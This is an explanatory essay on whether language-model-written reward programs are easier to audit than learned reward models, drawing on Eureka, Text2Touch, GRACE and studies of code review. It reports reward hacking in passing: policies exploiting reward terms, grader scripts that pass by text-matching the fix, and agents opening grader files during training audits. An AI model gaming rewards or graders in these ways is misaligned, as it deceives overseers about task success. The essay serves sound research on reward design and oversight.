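# Are Rewards Written as Code Easier to Audit than Learned Reward Models?

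## Three kinds of reward and what it means to audit one

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a rule called the reward function assigns a number to what it did, and training adjusts the system to make the total of these numbers as large as possible. A mistake in the reward function leads to mistakes in behaviour, because the system learns to do whatever scores highly, including things its designer never had in mind.

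Engineers used to write most reward functions by hand, as short programs. Language models now write many of them, and the people who build tools for this argue that a program is easier to check than the main alternative, a neural network that learns what to reward from human judgments. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "check" means. No published experiment seems to have given auditors both kinds of reward and compared the results, so the evidence is indirect.

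### Policies, returns and the goal behind the reward

A policy is the trained system's way of choosing actions. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function from the current state of the environment to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. Each time the policy acts, the reward function returns a number. Training aims to maximize the sum of these numbers over time, called the return. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor slightly below one. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz, 2026) uses a factor of 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 percent of its value.

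The most obvious reward is given only for finishing the task. It often fails, because a learner that never finishes the task by chance has nothing to learn from. In a small simulated world of four connected rooms, Nouri and colleagues gave one learner a point for reaching a goal tile and subtracted 0.002 per step. After 500,000 training steps, it reached the goal in 2 percent of trials on new layouts, and only when the goal was in the room where it started.

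So designers add intermediate rewards, such as for moving closer to an object or gripping it. This is called reward shaping, and each intermediate reward, with its weight, is a reward term. Each term also creates another opportunity for reward hacking, where the system gets a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want.

Once shaping comes in, the reward and the goal are plainly different things. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto drew that distinction in 2009, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, writes the resulting "reward design problem" as

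$$R^{*} \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards a designer might choose, $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy produced by training on reward $R$ in environment $M$, and $F$ scores that policy on the designer's true goal. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the randomness in training. The aim is to choose the reward whose trained policy does best on the true goal. If the task is to lift a cube and hold it for two seconds, $F$ could be the share of test episodes with a successful hold, so eight successes in ten would give 0.8.

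$F$ is outside $R$, and a whole training process stands between them. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the same reward can perform very differently under the same learning algorithm with different settings. So the text of a reward, however clear, doesn't by itself determine how well the resulting policy will do.

### What goes in and what comes out

Reward code takes in variables, such as the position of a gripper, the height of a cube or the speed of a joint, and outputs a number, often with a breakdown by term. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) stresses that such code doesn't need to do any perception, because it works only on variables that already have names. That is a large part of why people can read it. The limitation, as *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) observes, is that somebody has to supply those variables,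 which are readily available in a simulator but not in the real world. When Xie and colleagues moved their trained policies onto a real robot arm, they needed a depth camera and an image-segmentation model to estimate where the cubes were.

A learned reward model is a neural network that takes in a state, usually with an action, and outputs a number. Nobody writes down what that number should be. In a typical set-up, used in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people watch pairs of clips of an agent with the same starting point, goal and obstacles, and pick the clip they prefer. The network gives each step a reward, and a clip's score is the sum of its rewards.

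A formula called the Bradley–Terry model then turns two scores into a predicted choice. If clip A has score $S_A$ and clip B has score $S_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_A - S_B)}}$$

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives about 73 percent, and a lead of three gives about 95. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices people made. Since only the difference enters the formula, adding ten points to both scores leaves the prediction unchanged, and a score of 7 has no meaning on its own.

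A reward model can also be learned from demonstrations instead of comparisons. This method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward under which an expert's behaviour scores well. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem as ill-posed, because several distinct rewards can explain the same expert's behaviour. This should worry an auditor a little, since a model can fit all of its data and still reward something other than what the expert was trying to achieve.

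A vision-language score comes from a model that compares images or video of the behaviour with a sentence describing the task. The model usually gives a number for how well they match, but sometimes it only answers a question, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?", an example from Klissarov and colleagues. This kind of reward needs neither named variables nor new human judgments. The model has usually learned from pictures and text gathered for other purposes.

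### How a language model arrives at a reward program

People have long designed rewards by trial and error. In a survey that Ma and colleagues cite, 92 percent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they worked this way, and 89 percent said the resulting rewards were suboptimal. The newer systems automate the trial and error. They propose a reward, train a policy on it, evaluate the policy, revise the reward and repeat.

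Eureka, a system built by Ma and colleagues, runs the loop with the language model GPT-4. It gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the environment's source code, with any existing reward removed. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward programs. Eureka trains a policy on each one that runs, measures how well the policies do on $F$, and keeps the best program. It then sends GPT-4 a summary of how the value of each reward term changed during training, because the final score alone doesn't show which term caused a problem, and GPT-4 writes 16 revisions. Each run has five rounds and each task gets five runs, so Eureka generates 400 candidate programs in the search for one reward.

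Candidate programs from the same round can produce very different policies. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reproduces one round of Eureka's method on a task in which a robot arm must press a button. The language model wrote eight programs that all passed the automatic checks, but the resulting policies' success rates ranged from 0 to 89 percent. The study also suggests that later rounds mostly adjust coefficients, since most of these programs are weighted sums.

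Systems differ in who or what does the evaluating. Eureka has access to $F$. Text2Reward can show a person videos of the policy at work, called rollouts, and ask for comments. Others ask a vision-language model to rate frames from the rollouts. That model helps choose between programs, but the reward that trains the policy is still code.

### A reward for lifting a cube

Here is a small reward program of the sort these systems produce. It is made up for illustration, out of standard parts.

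```python
import math

MAX_STEPS = 200                        # the episode stops here at the latest

def cube_reward(gripper_to_cube, cube_height, target_height, held_seconds):
    d = gripper_to_cube                # distance in metres
    h = cube_height / target_height    # 0 on the table, 1 at the target

    reach = 1 - math.tanh(5 * d)       # paid every step
    lift = 2 * h                       # paid every step

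    done = held_seconds >= 2.0         # cube held at the target for two seconds
    bonus = 50 if done else 0          # paid once: done ends the episode

    return reach + lift + bonus, done
```

Tanh starts at 0 and flattens out at 1, so the reach term is 1 when the gripper is at the cube, about 0.54 at ten centimetres and about 0.01 at half a metre. *ManiSkill3* (2024), a robot simulator, commonly uses the same shape for distance rewards. One cube-grasping reward there multiplies the distance by 15 instead of 5, which lowers the value at ten centimetres to about 0.1. The lift term grows in proportion to height and reaches 2 at the target. The program has a flaw related to one that Nouri and colleagues had to remove after a policy learned to hover at an intermediate height and collect reward without finishing the lift.

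Working reward code tends to be longer. The engineered reward for the same kind of task in *FOCUS* (2026), a robot-learning paper, has at least six weighted terms. Two of them reward lifting. One has a weight of 15 and a threshold of 4 centimetres, and the other is graded, with a weight of 5 and a target height of 10 centimetres. Each term is listed with the name of a function, so a reader must also find that function to know exactly what the term rewards.

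### Four questions for an audit

An audit of a reward checks what the reward scores highly, whether maximising it produces the intended behaviour, and whether a correction works. People who call a reward easy to audit often mean only part of this. It helps to ask separately whether a person can read what the reward scores highly, predict the behaviour it will produce, test it, and correct it.

Reading is where code has its plainest advantage. Anyone who knows what tanh does can list the payments in the cube program in a minute or two, while a neural network that put out exactly the same numbers would offer no such list. (The sentence behind a vision-language score is perfectly readable too, but this can mislead, since the payment depends on how the model matches pictures to that sentence.)

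Predicting behaviour takes more work. An auditor has to add up the rewards over a whole episode, for every course of action the environment allows, and work out which total is largest. They then have to guess whether training will find that behaviour or a different one. The eight button-pressing programs show that code can run without errors and still train a useless policy. Nobody asked a careful reader to check the programs, so they don't show that one would have missed the problem.

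An auditor can test all three kinds of reward without reading them, since each outputs a number for any behaviour the auditor feeds in. Yu and colleagues sort the existing methods into three groups. An auditor can train a policy on the reward and see how it does, which is direct but doesn't separate the quality of the reward from the quality of the learning algorithm. They can also measure how far the reward is from a trusted one, if one exists, or convert it into a form that is easier to inspect, such as a plot.

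Other checks take less work, and some of them catch very little. While developing its method, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* screened roughly 600 candidate programs by testing whether each one gave more reward to an expert's behaviour than to random behaviour. The screen rejected none. Either the programs were all sound in that respect or the test was too easy, and an auditor who saw only the passes could not tell which.

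Correction means changing the reward and confirming that the behaviour changes as intended. With code, somebody edits a line. With a learned model, they might collect more comparisons and retrain the network, and with a vision-language score, they might reword the sentence. They usually have to train the policy again before they know whether the fix worked.

Correcting a reward program doesn't always require reading it, either. In the feedback experiments of Xie and colleagues, the person giving feedback could see the rollout video and the learning curve but none of the code. One task was to make a simulated four-legged robot lie down, but the instruction didn't specify which way up. The feedback was that its torso should be "top down, not bottom up", and the language model rewrote the program accordingly. The researchers acted as the users themselves, so this shows that such correction is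 possible, but not how well outsiders would do it.

Reward code can be readable without being hand-written, though arguments about it often treat the two as the same property. Code can be learned from data, just as a neural network can. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), for example, recovers reward programs from expert demonstrations. Other methods combine writing and learning. In R\*, one of the 14 methods covered in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a language model writes the reward program and also writes critic programs that compare stretches of behaviour. The method then refits the numbers in the reward to those comparisons, using the same Bradley–Terry formula that is used to train learned reward models. An auditor can read the finished program, but to find out why a weight is 0.3 and not 0.5, they would have to examine the comparisons and the critics that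 made them.

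## The case for reward code: it can be read and changed

The main argument for reward code is that engineers can more easily find the source of a problem. A neural reward model spreads what it has learned over a very large number of weights, so an engineer who suspects that it rewards the wrong thing has no obvious place to start. A program puts each reward term on its own line or two, where the engineer can find it, work out what it does, change it and train again.

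Ma and colleagues argue that Eureka's reward code is easier to read and change than two alternatives. They describe inverse reinforcement learning as producing "non-interpretable black-box reward functions", and they say most methods that use pretrained models as rewards return only a number, which is hard to interpret or adapt. Xie and colleagues also present Text2Reward's programs as interpretable. Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues make the strongest claim in *OCALM* (2024), where they describe their system's reward programs as inherently interpretable. The system turns a task description into a program about relations between objects.

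Sapora and colleagues add that such programs may stay manageable because a reward is often far simpler to write down than the behaviour that earns it. A few lines of code can check whether a door is open, while the policy that finds and opens it may need millions of weights. The main exception they name is a reward such as "navigate to the cat", which requires recognising a cat in an image, a task that is very hard to write as explicit rules.

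### Eureka's side-by-side comparison

In the appendix to their 2023 paper, Ma and colleagues show two rewards side by side for PushBlock, a task in which a pair of simulated robot hands pushes two blocks to two separate goals. The researchers who built the benchmark wrote one, and GPT-4 wrote the other.

The human-written function takes nearly 40 inputs and still contains several abandoned, commented-out formulas. One comment says the total includes orientation, action regularisation, a success bonus and a fall penalty, but the formula below it adds up only how close each hand is to its block and how close the blocks are to their goals. The function also computes a penalty for large actions but never uses it. GPT-4's program takes five inputs and adds four named terms with equal weights. Ma and colleagues call it "clean and interpretable, amenable to post-hoc human inspection and editing".

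Some of this contrast arises because the human function also counts successes and determines when an episode restarts, which GPT-4's program doesn't have to do. For a different experiment, Ma and colleagues stripped human-written rewards down to the parts that affect the result, and the one for a catching task came to five statements. So human-written rewards can be just as clean, but generated ones have the advantage of not needing this cleanup.

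GPT-4's program has its own problem, which is quick to find because the code is short and easy to read. The program appears to reward the wrong task. It measures how far a single object is from both goals and never refers to a second block. Going by the listing, a policy gets the most from those terms by parking one block at either goal, and gets nothing for moving the other.

### What program text makes possible

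Reward code can name its terms and state the units of its inputs. In the cube program from the previous section, a comment specifies that the gripper's distance is in metres. If the simulator supplied centimetres, a gripper ten centimetres from the cube would get a reach reward of 1 − tanh(50), which is practically zero, instead of 0.54. A neural network would also go wrong with the wrong unit, but it has no line that records which unit the input should be in.

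Named terms can also be logged one at a time, which is how Eureka gets the summaries it sends to GPT-4. In one case, the task was to make a simulated humanoid run as fast as possible. The log showed the speed term climbing from about 1 to 204 during training while the posture term stayed at about 3.3, so posture had almost no influence on the total. Both terms had the form $e^{x/T}$, where $x$ is the speed or the height of the torso and $T$ is a scaling constant. GPT-4 raised $T$ from 1 to 5 for speed and from 1 to 10 for posture. At the same speed and posture, the speed term fell from 204 to $204^{1/5}$, or about 2.9, and the posture term fell from 3.3 to about 1.1. GPT-4 also added a penalty for energy use, and the policy's score on the true goal rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

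Ma and colleagues tested how much these logs help by removing them and giving GPT-4 only the overall score. The average result across nine simulated-robot tasks fell by 28.6 percent. This is good evidence that a breakdown by term helps with debugging, although GPT-4, rather than a person, did the debugging.

People can also compare two versions of reward code line by line. Sapora and colleagues print successive versions of a reward for a small grid world in which an agent has to reach an object. An early version gave the full 100 points if the agent was on or next to the object, or if the object had disappeared from the grid. A later version gave the points only if the object was in the cell directly in front of the agent. Comparing the two shows exactly how the definition of success changed. Subtracting one set of neural weights from another gives a long list of numbers with no description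 of what changed.

Such a comparison can catch changes that people miss. In one Eureka session, a person giving written feedback between versions noticed that GPT-4 had dropped a penalty for a low torso and asked for it back. The same revision had dropped a reward for torso height, which the person didn't mention and which was still missing from the next version. They may not have wanted that reward, but a line-by-line comparison would have listed both deletions.

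An auditor can also edit the program and rerun it on old rollouts. If the rollouts include the variables the program needs, the auditor can change one weight and see how the reward for every recorded step changes, without training anything. A learned reward model can be rerun too, but it normally returns only a total for each step, so the auditor can't see which part of the reward changed. In both cases, the rollouts come from policies trained on an earlier reward, and a policy trained on the new reward may behave differently.

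Finally, software can check a program without running it. Eureka has GPT-4 write in a restricted form of Python that declares the type of each input, so a compiler can reject some mistakes before training starts. Ordinary code checkers also report variables that a program sets but never uses. One would have flagged the unused action penalty in the human-written PushBlock reward, and the constant `rotation_temp` in one of GPT-4's programs for turning an object in a robot hand. The program sets this constant to 20, but the formula has its own 20 typed in directly, so editing the constant to make the reward more forgiving would have no effect.

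### Shorter programs in Text2Touch

Most papers support the claim that reward code is readable by giving an example or two. In *Text2Touch*, Field, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the code. They adapted Eureka's method to a four-fingered robot hand with touch sensors, which had to hold an object off its palm and rotate it about three axes. They compared the resulting rewards with one that people had carefully tuned for the same task in an earlier project.

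They tried five language models with four styles of prompt and generated 100 programs for each combination, or 2,000 in total. They first used each program in a training run of 150 million simulation steps. They then used the best program from each combination in a run of 8 billion steps, which they repeated five times. The table gives the best result for each model and the size of the program that produced it.

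| Author of the reward | Variables used | Lines of code | Halstead volume | Rotations per episode | Episode length (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (baseline) | 66 | 111 | 2,576 | 4.92 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7 | 24 | 370 | 5.48 | 24.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5 | 31 | 211 | 5.41 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 35 | 317 | 5.46 | 24.4 |
| o3-mini | 6 | 27 | 281 | 5.38 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 43 | 994 | 5.26 | 22.9 |

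Halstead volume is a measure of program size that the computer scientist Maurice Halstead proposed in the 1970s. It treats a program as a string of operators, such as + and =, and operands, such as variables and numbers. If $N$ is the total number of these symbols and $\eta$ is the number of different ones, the volume is

$$V = N \log_2 \eta$$

The line `lift = 2 * h` in the cube program has five symbols, all different, so its volume is $5 \log_2 5$, or about 11.6. The volume is roughly the number of bits needed to write the program down if every symbol takes the same number of bits.

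Field and colleagues report that the generated rewards use about a tenth of the baseline's variables, a quarter of its lines and an eighth of its Halstead volume. In the abstract, they call the rewards "an order of magnitude shorter and simpler", which fits the variables much better than the lines. They conclude that the generated rewards are easier to interpret, which is plausible because a reader has to keep track of 7 variables instead of 66. But Halstead volume doesn't measure what the names mean. Renaming every variable to a random string of letters would make the program much harder to read without changing the volume. Turning a penalty into a bonus by changing a minus to a plus would also barely affect the volume.

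The researchers counted only the body of each reward function, which leaves out some relevant code. Each generated function receives a success bonus and a penalty for ending early as inputs, and no program worked without them. Other code decides when the bonus and penalty apply, and the researchers deliberately withheld those conditions from the language models. An auditor who read only the 24 lines from Gemini would see that success earns a bonus but would not learn what counts as success.

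The generated rewards produced more rotation than the human one, but their values correlated only weakly to moderately with its values (0.30 to 0.47), so they are not simply shorter versions of it. In simulation, their policies also ended episodes sooner, so some of the extra code in the human reward may have made its policy more stable. On the real hand, however, the three generated rewards that the researchers tested averaged 1.18 to 1.37 full turns, against 0.99 for the human reward, and their episodes lasted at least slightly longer. Of those three, DeepSeek-R1's reward performed best and was also the longest program.

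### GRACE: recovering a program from demonstrations

Eureka and Text2Touch start from a description of the task and a way to score the trained policy. GRACE needs neither, because it works from recordings of an expert. Sapora and colleagues, who presented GRACE at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, describe the resulting reward as code that people can inspect and verify.

In the first of the method's three stages, a language model uses some of the expert's recordings to write an initial set of reward programs. The programs are meant to give high rewards to states the expert reached and low rewards to states from other recordings, which at first come from an agent acting at random. The language model can also pick out the expert states that complete the task, so that the program doesn't reward every step along the way.

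The second stage is an evolutionary search. GRACE gives each program $r$ a fitness score,

$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim S_e}[\log D_r(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim S_n}[\log(1 - D_r(s))]$$

where $S_e$ is the set of expert states, $S_n$ is the set of negative states, and

$$D_r(s) = \frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

$D_r(s)$ estimates the probability that state $s$ came from the expert, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ there. Fitness can be at most zero. For simplicity, suppose $\pi$ is 1. A program that gives 2 to expert states and −2 to negative ones then has a fitness of about −0.25. Swapping the rewards would lower its fitness to about −4.25.

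GRACE picks programs to revise, favouring those with higher fitness. It gives the language model the source code of the chosen program, a sample of states that the program scored badly, and the reward the program gave to each. The model then writes a corrected version. GRACE keeps the best programs and repeats the process for up to 100 generations in the main experiments.

In the third stage, GRACE trains a policy on the best program and adds the policy's behaviour to the negative examples. If the policy has found a way to get reward without doing what the expert did, the next round of revisions can use that as evidence. Sapora and colleagues ran this stage ten times for simulated walking and running robots. They skipped it for the grid world and for tasks in an Android phone's clock app, where they judged the recordings were enough.

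GRACE's reward programs were highly accurate. The researchers used 20 levels of the grid world, BabyAI, which has instructions such as going to a red ball or opening a door. They gave GRACE at most 16 recordings per level and tested its programs on hundreds of others. With eight expert recordings per level, the programs reached an accuracy of 1.0, meaning they scored every expert state above the negative ones. The clock-app rewards also reached 1.0.

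Sapora and colleagues also trained policies on the finished BabyAI programs. On 16 of the 20 levels, these policies succeeded at least as often as policies trained on the game's true reward. On every level, they also did at least as well as GAIL, a method that learns a neural reward, although GAIL had 2,000 expert recordings per level and GRACE had eight. But GRACE's programs read a grid of codes that identify each object and its colour, while GAIL's network worked from images. Part of the gap may therefore come from the inputs rather than the use of code.

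Perfect accuracy also didn't guarantee a good reward. On one new level, the agent had to find a key and open the door of the same colour. Policies trained on GRACE's reward succeeded 35 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for policies trained on the true reward. On a level where two doors had to be opened in a set order, GRACE often proposed programs that ignored the order. On another, where the agent had to move two balls to different rooms, the programs sometimes rewarded picking them up and dropping them anywhere. A random agent presumably makes these mistakes very rarely, so the negative recordings would seldom reveal the problem. Someone who knew the task and read the program could notice that it never checks the order of the doors. Sapora and colleagues say that adding a suitable negative recording easily fixes such errors, but they don't say how they found the errors.

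Reading the clock-app reward also turns up choices that a user might want to know about. The code is about 220 lines long, and most of it extracts times from the screen and the instruction. It gives the full 100 points when the right digits are on the timer, even if nobody has started it. It treats a number with no unit as minutes, and if it can't find a number at all, it defaults to one minute. These choices may all be sensible for the task, but they would be hard to discover from a few successful runs.

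### Has anyone measured whether readers find flaws?

These examples show what a careful reader could do with a reward program, but the studies did not test how often readers do it. Ma and colleagues asked 20 people to compare videos of a running robot, not to review code. The people who gave feedback in Xie and colleagues' experiments didn't see the code either. Field and colleagues measured the size of programs. Sapora and colleagues trained policies on their programs, checked the programs against unseen recordings, and counted how often the search reused its own functions. None of these studies gave people a program with a known flaw and recorded whether they found it.

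The published programs do allow a rough test, because anyone can read them. Eureka's paper illustrates its method with a reward for turning an object in a robot hand, and one of the terms is a penalty for turning it too fast. For a speed $\omega$ above 0.5 radians per second, the penalty is

$$0.2 \, e^{-5(\omega - 0.5)}$$

The penalty shrinks as the speed rises, from about 0.12 at 0.6 radians per second to almost nothing at 2. The term has the right name but does nearly the opposite of what the name suggests. Another program in the paper uses the same kind of formula with different constants. It scored higher than the previous version, which had no such term, so someone looking only at the scores would have had no reason to suspect a mistake.

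GRACE's reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has a similar problem. Its comments describe a strong bonus when the first two inputs are negative, as they typically are for the expert. But the code multiplies the negative number by 2 and adds the result to the reward, which lowers it. Combined with a later term, an input of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5 points, while an input of +1 lowers it by only 2. The program also refers to its inputs by number, so a reader has to look up what each one measures before judging whether this matters.

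In an example from Text2Touch, the reward program logs one term with the wrong sign. It adds up to half a point when the object moves slowly but records the same amount as a penalty. The training summary returned to the language model therefore lists a steady penalty of 0.49 when the policy was receiving a bonus of 0.49. Logging each term helps only if the logged values are right, and here the same language model wrote both the reward and the log.

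An advantage of code is that a reader can confirm all of these mistakes from the text with a little arithmetic, which would be impossible with a page of neural weights. But the papers present these programs as examples of readable or effective rewards and don't mention the mistakes. In each case the name or comment describes the apparent purpose, and the formula does something else. A reviewer who skims the names would probably approve all three. The language models that wrote these programs date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may well make fewer such errors.

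## The case that machine-written reward programs escape human review

Anyone who worked through the formulas could have found the mistakes in the published reward programs described above, yet the papers print them without comment. People who worry about AI-written code would expect this. They argue that a language model can write a program much faster than a person can read it. A search like Eureka's can write hundreds of programs and keep the one whose policy scores best without anyone reading a line. The winning program has sensible names and helpful comments, so it looks as if somebody has already checked it. In practice, the person formally in charge skims the program and approves it.

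This argument comes mainly from people who review ordinary software, as does almost all the evidence about it. Much of that evidence concerns pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase that someone should review before they are merged. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites two measurements of the imbalance between writing and reading code. In 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding agent, the number of lines added rose by 281 percent in the first month, but the gain faded after two months. In teams that used AI heavily, review time per pull request rose by 91 percent.

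### How long would it take to read one search?

Under its published settings, Eureka generates 400 reward programs for each task, over 25 rounds split evenly across five runs. Ma and colleagues tested 29 tasks, for a total of roughly 11,600 programs.

Two experiments with programmers give a range for how long it might take to read a reward program. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), participants had up to ten minutes to review a Python file of about 77 lines. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), participants took an average of 133.5 seconds to check a single statement about what a short function returns. The main example in the Eureka paper has around two dozen lines, so the time needed to read it probably falls between these two figures.

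| What someone reads | Programs | At 133.5 seconds each | At 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final program for one task | 1 | 2.2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| The best program from every round | 25 | 56 minutes | 4.2 hours |
| One run | 80 | 3 hours | 13 hours |
| The whole search for one task | 400 | 15 hours | 67 hours |
| The searches for all 29 tasks | 11,600 | 430 hours | 1,933 hours |

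Nobody reads all the reward programs Eureka wrote, because doing so would take between two and eight working days for one task and could take most of a year for the whole paper.

But an auditor doesn't need to read all 400 programs. Only one trains the final policy, and reading it takes ten minutes at most. The other 399 matter mainly because the search chose the final program by comparing them all on a score. Suppose the score counts a cube as lifted whenever it is above the table, even if it is resting on the robot's wrist. A search through 400 programs is more likely than a single attempt to turn up one that trains the robot to rest the cube on its wrist, and the search would then keep that program. Reading the scoring rule would help an auditor catch this problem much more than reading the rejected programs would. The rule may be quite short, since in 20 of Eureka's 29 tasks it is a yes-or-no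 test of success.

Nobody reads the reward programs during a search because there are too many candidates, but that is a poor reason not to read the one the search selects.

### Short rewards and long graders

The argument also assumes that the program is long, but most robot reward programs aren't. The revised Eureka example is 0.5 times a reward for the right rotation, plus 0.3 times a reward for keeping the fingertips close, minus 0.2 times a penalty for speed. The best generated programs in Text2Touch were 24 to 43 lines long. An auditor also has to look up the code that defines success, but can still finish the review in one sitting.

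Rewards for language-model agents often come from a grader, which is code that decides whether the agent's work earns reward. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the parts of a task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work: a written instruction, a container (a packaged copy of the software the agent works with), a suite of tests and a reference solution. A reader can't judge whether the reward is right from the tests alone, because they might, for example, check for a file whose name the instruction never mentions or rely on a program that the container doesn't include.

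There can also be a huge number of these graders. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 807,693 training tasks from real software changes on GitHub, a site where developers share code. For each task, a language model writes a script that must fail on the code before the change and pass on the code after it. Some scripts did this by searching the source code for the text of the fix without running any of it, so a language model also checks for this trick and rejects scripts that use it.

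Reading those scripts at ten minutes each would take about 135,000 hours, or 67 years of full-time work, not counting the containers. The researchers instead used a language model to judge task quality, and it was right 78.72 percent of the time on a human-labelled set. If it were equally accurate on the whole collection, it would misjudge about 172,000 tasks.

People can still review graders when there are only a few hundred of them. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026) describes a benchmark whose tasks all went through automated checks and then two rounds of human review, with two AI agents assisting. The reviewers rejected about 25 percent of the tasks, so the effort was worthwhile. But human review doesn't guarantee a sound result. People had also verified all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that 28 of them later needed revision.

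Auditors can also start from what the agents did. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes regular audits of 147 training environments, each covering between 10,000 and 100,000 recorded sessions. Automated checks looked for behavior such as an agent opening the grader's files. The auditors then took the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment, reconstructed the work the agent had handed in, and checked what that work did. This takes far less reading than going through every session, but it can reveal only flaws that some agent has already encountered.

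The argument that there is too much reward code for people to review is therefore weak for a single robot reward and very strong for hundreds of thousands of graders. For a few hundred graders, its strength depends on how much review time someone is willing to fund.

### Do reviewers notice what is wrong?

A reviewer who has time to read a short program can still miss a mistake in it. In the most relevant experiment, Kaufman and colleagues showed 86 Python programmers functions paired with assertions, which are lines of code stating something that must be true of a function's output. An assertion resembles a reward because both are small pieces of code that define a good result. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions, and each programmer judged ten items.

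The programmers recognised 74 percent of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones as incorrect, which is no better than chance. They were about equally confident in both cases.

The widest gap came from a function that returns the elements two lists share, each listed once. The faulty assertion built its expected answer from the first list without removing duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function should return [1], but the assertion passes only if it returns [1, 1]. Only 10 percent of the people who saw this assertion realised it was wrong, while 92 percent of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

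Suppose that 20 out of every 100 programs are wrong. At such rates, reviewers would approve about 59 of the 80 good programs and 10 of the 20 bad ones. Review would therefore reduce the share of wrong programs only from 20 percent to about 15 percent.

Kaufman and colleagues added plain-English comments to most of the assertions, but even exact comments did not make people significantly more accurate. Vague comments, which left out something the assertion checked, raised average confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5. Accuracy with vague comments was 54 percent, compared with 63 percent with no comment, though that difference could be due to chance. The name of Eureka's speed penalty is a bit like a vague comment. It correctly indicates that the term subtracts something for speed, but not that the amount shrinks as speed increases.

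People do seem to like explanations, however. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between pairs of security fixes, and a clear account of how the fix worked was one of the things that persuaded them. The experiment measured preference, not whether anyone found a bug. Still, the two results together suggest that good comments make approval more likely but not more accurate.

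More time might help. Programmers who caught an incorrect assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, while those who missed it spent 97. Experience didn't seem to help, since neither years of programming nor skill in Python predicted who did better. The participants were answering an online survey about functions they had no stake in, so an engineer checking their own robot's reward may well do better. No comparable experiment seems to exist for reward code.

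### Do people approve AI-written code too easily?

Many people distrust AI-written code, so the claim that they approve it without careful review is only partly right. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and most said they initially trusted pull requests written by AI less than those written by people. Iannone and colleagues found a similar prejudice. Each time participants chose between two fixes, the researchers told them that one came from a person and the other from an AI. Participants tended to switch to the fix labeled as human, even though language models had written both.

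Distrust doesn't necessarily lead to better checking. Khojah and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all of it, but some was labelled as written by a language model. The label made the practitioners look at the code for longer, by up to 60 percent for one of the more complex pieces. But their eyes moved across the lines in the same way with or without the label. The researchers take this to mean that they read the labelled code no more thoroughly, even though many said they had. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't record how many people found them.

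Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written pull requests, across 11,429 reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent between their earliest and latest reviews. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects went down. The study didn't measure code quality directly, so the agents might have improved, and even in the second half most reviews didn't end in approval.

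Other evidence is mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-written pull requests got no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing when there was any. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25 percent of the 116 respondents said they read every line of AI-written code before running it, and nearly all had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Respondents who read more carefully reported this less often.

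*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to explain all this. It draws on 1,263 web articles and 1,837 Reddit threads. A language model labelled the points they made, and the researchers used these to build a map of 26 factors and 67 links between them. Three of the factors closely match the argument about reward code: reviewers with too much to read start skimming, polished code makes them less wary, and no human author can explain why the code is the way it is. The map also includes an opposing effect, in which suspicious reviewers read more closely.

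The study is good evidence that practitioners believe in these mechanisms, but it can't show how common they are or whether reviewers miss more bugs because of them. People who write about code review online are not a random sample, some of the documents may be machine-written, and the study presents its theory as a proposal for others to test.

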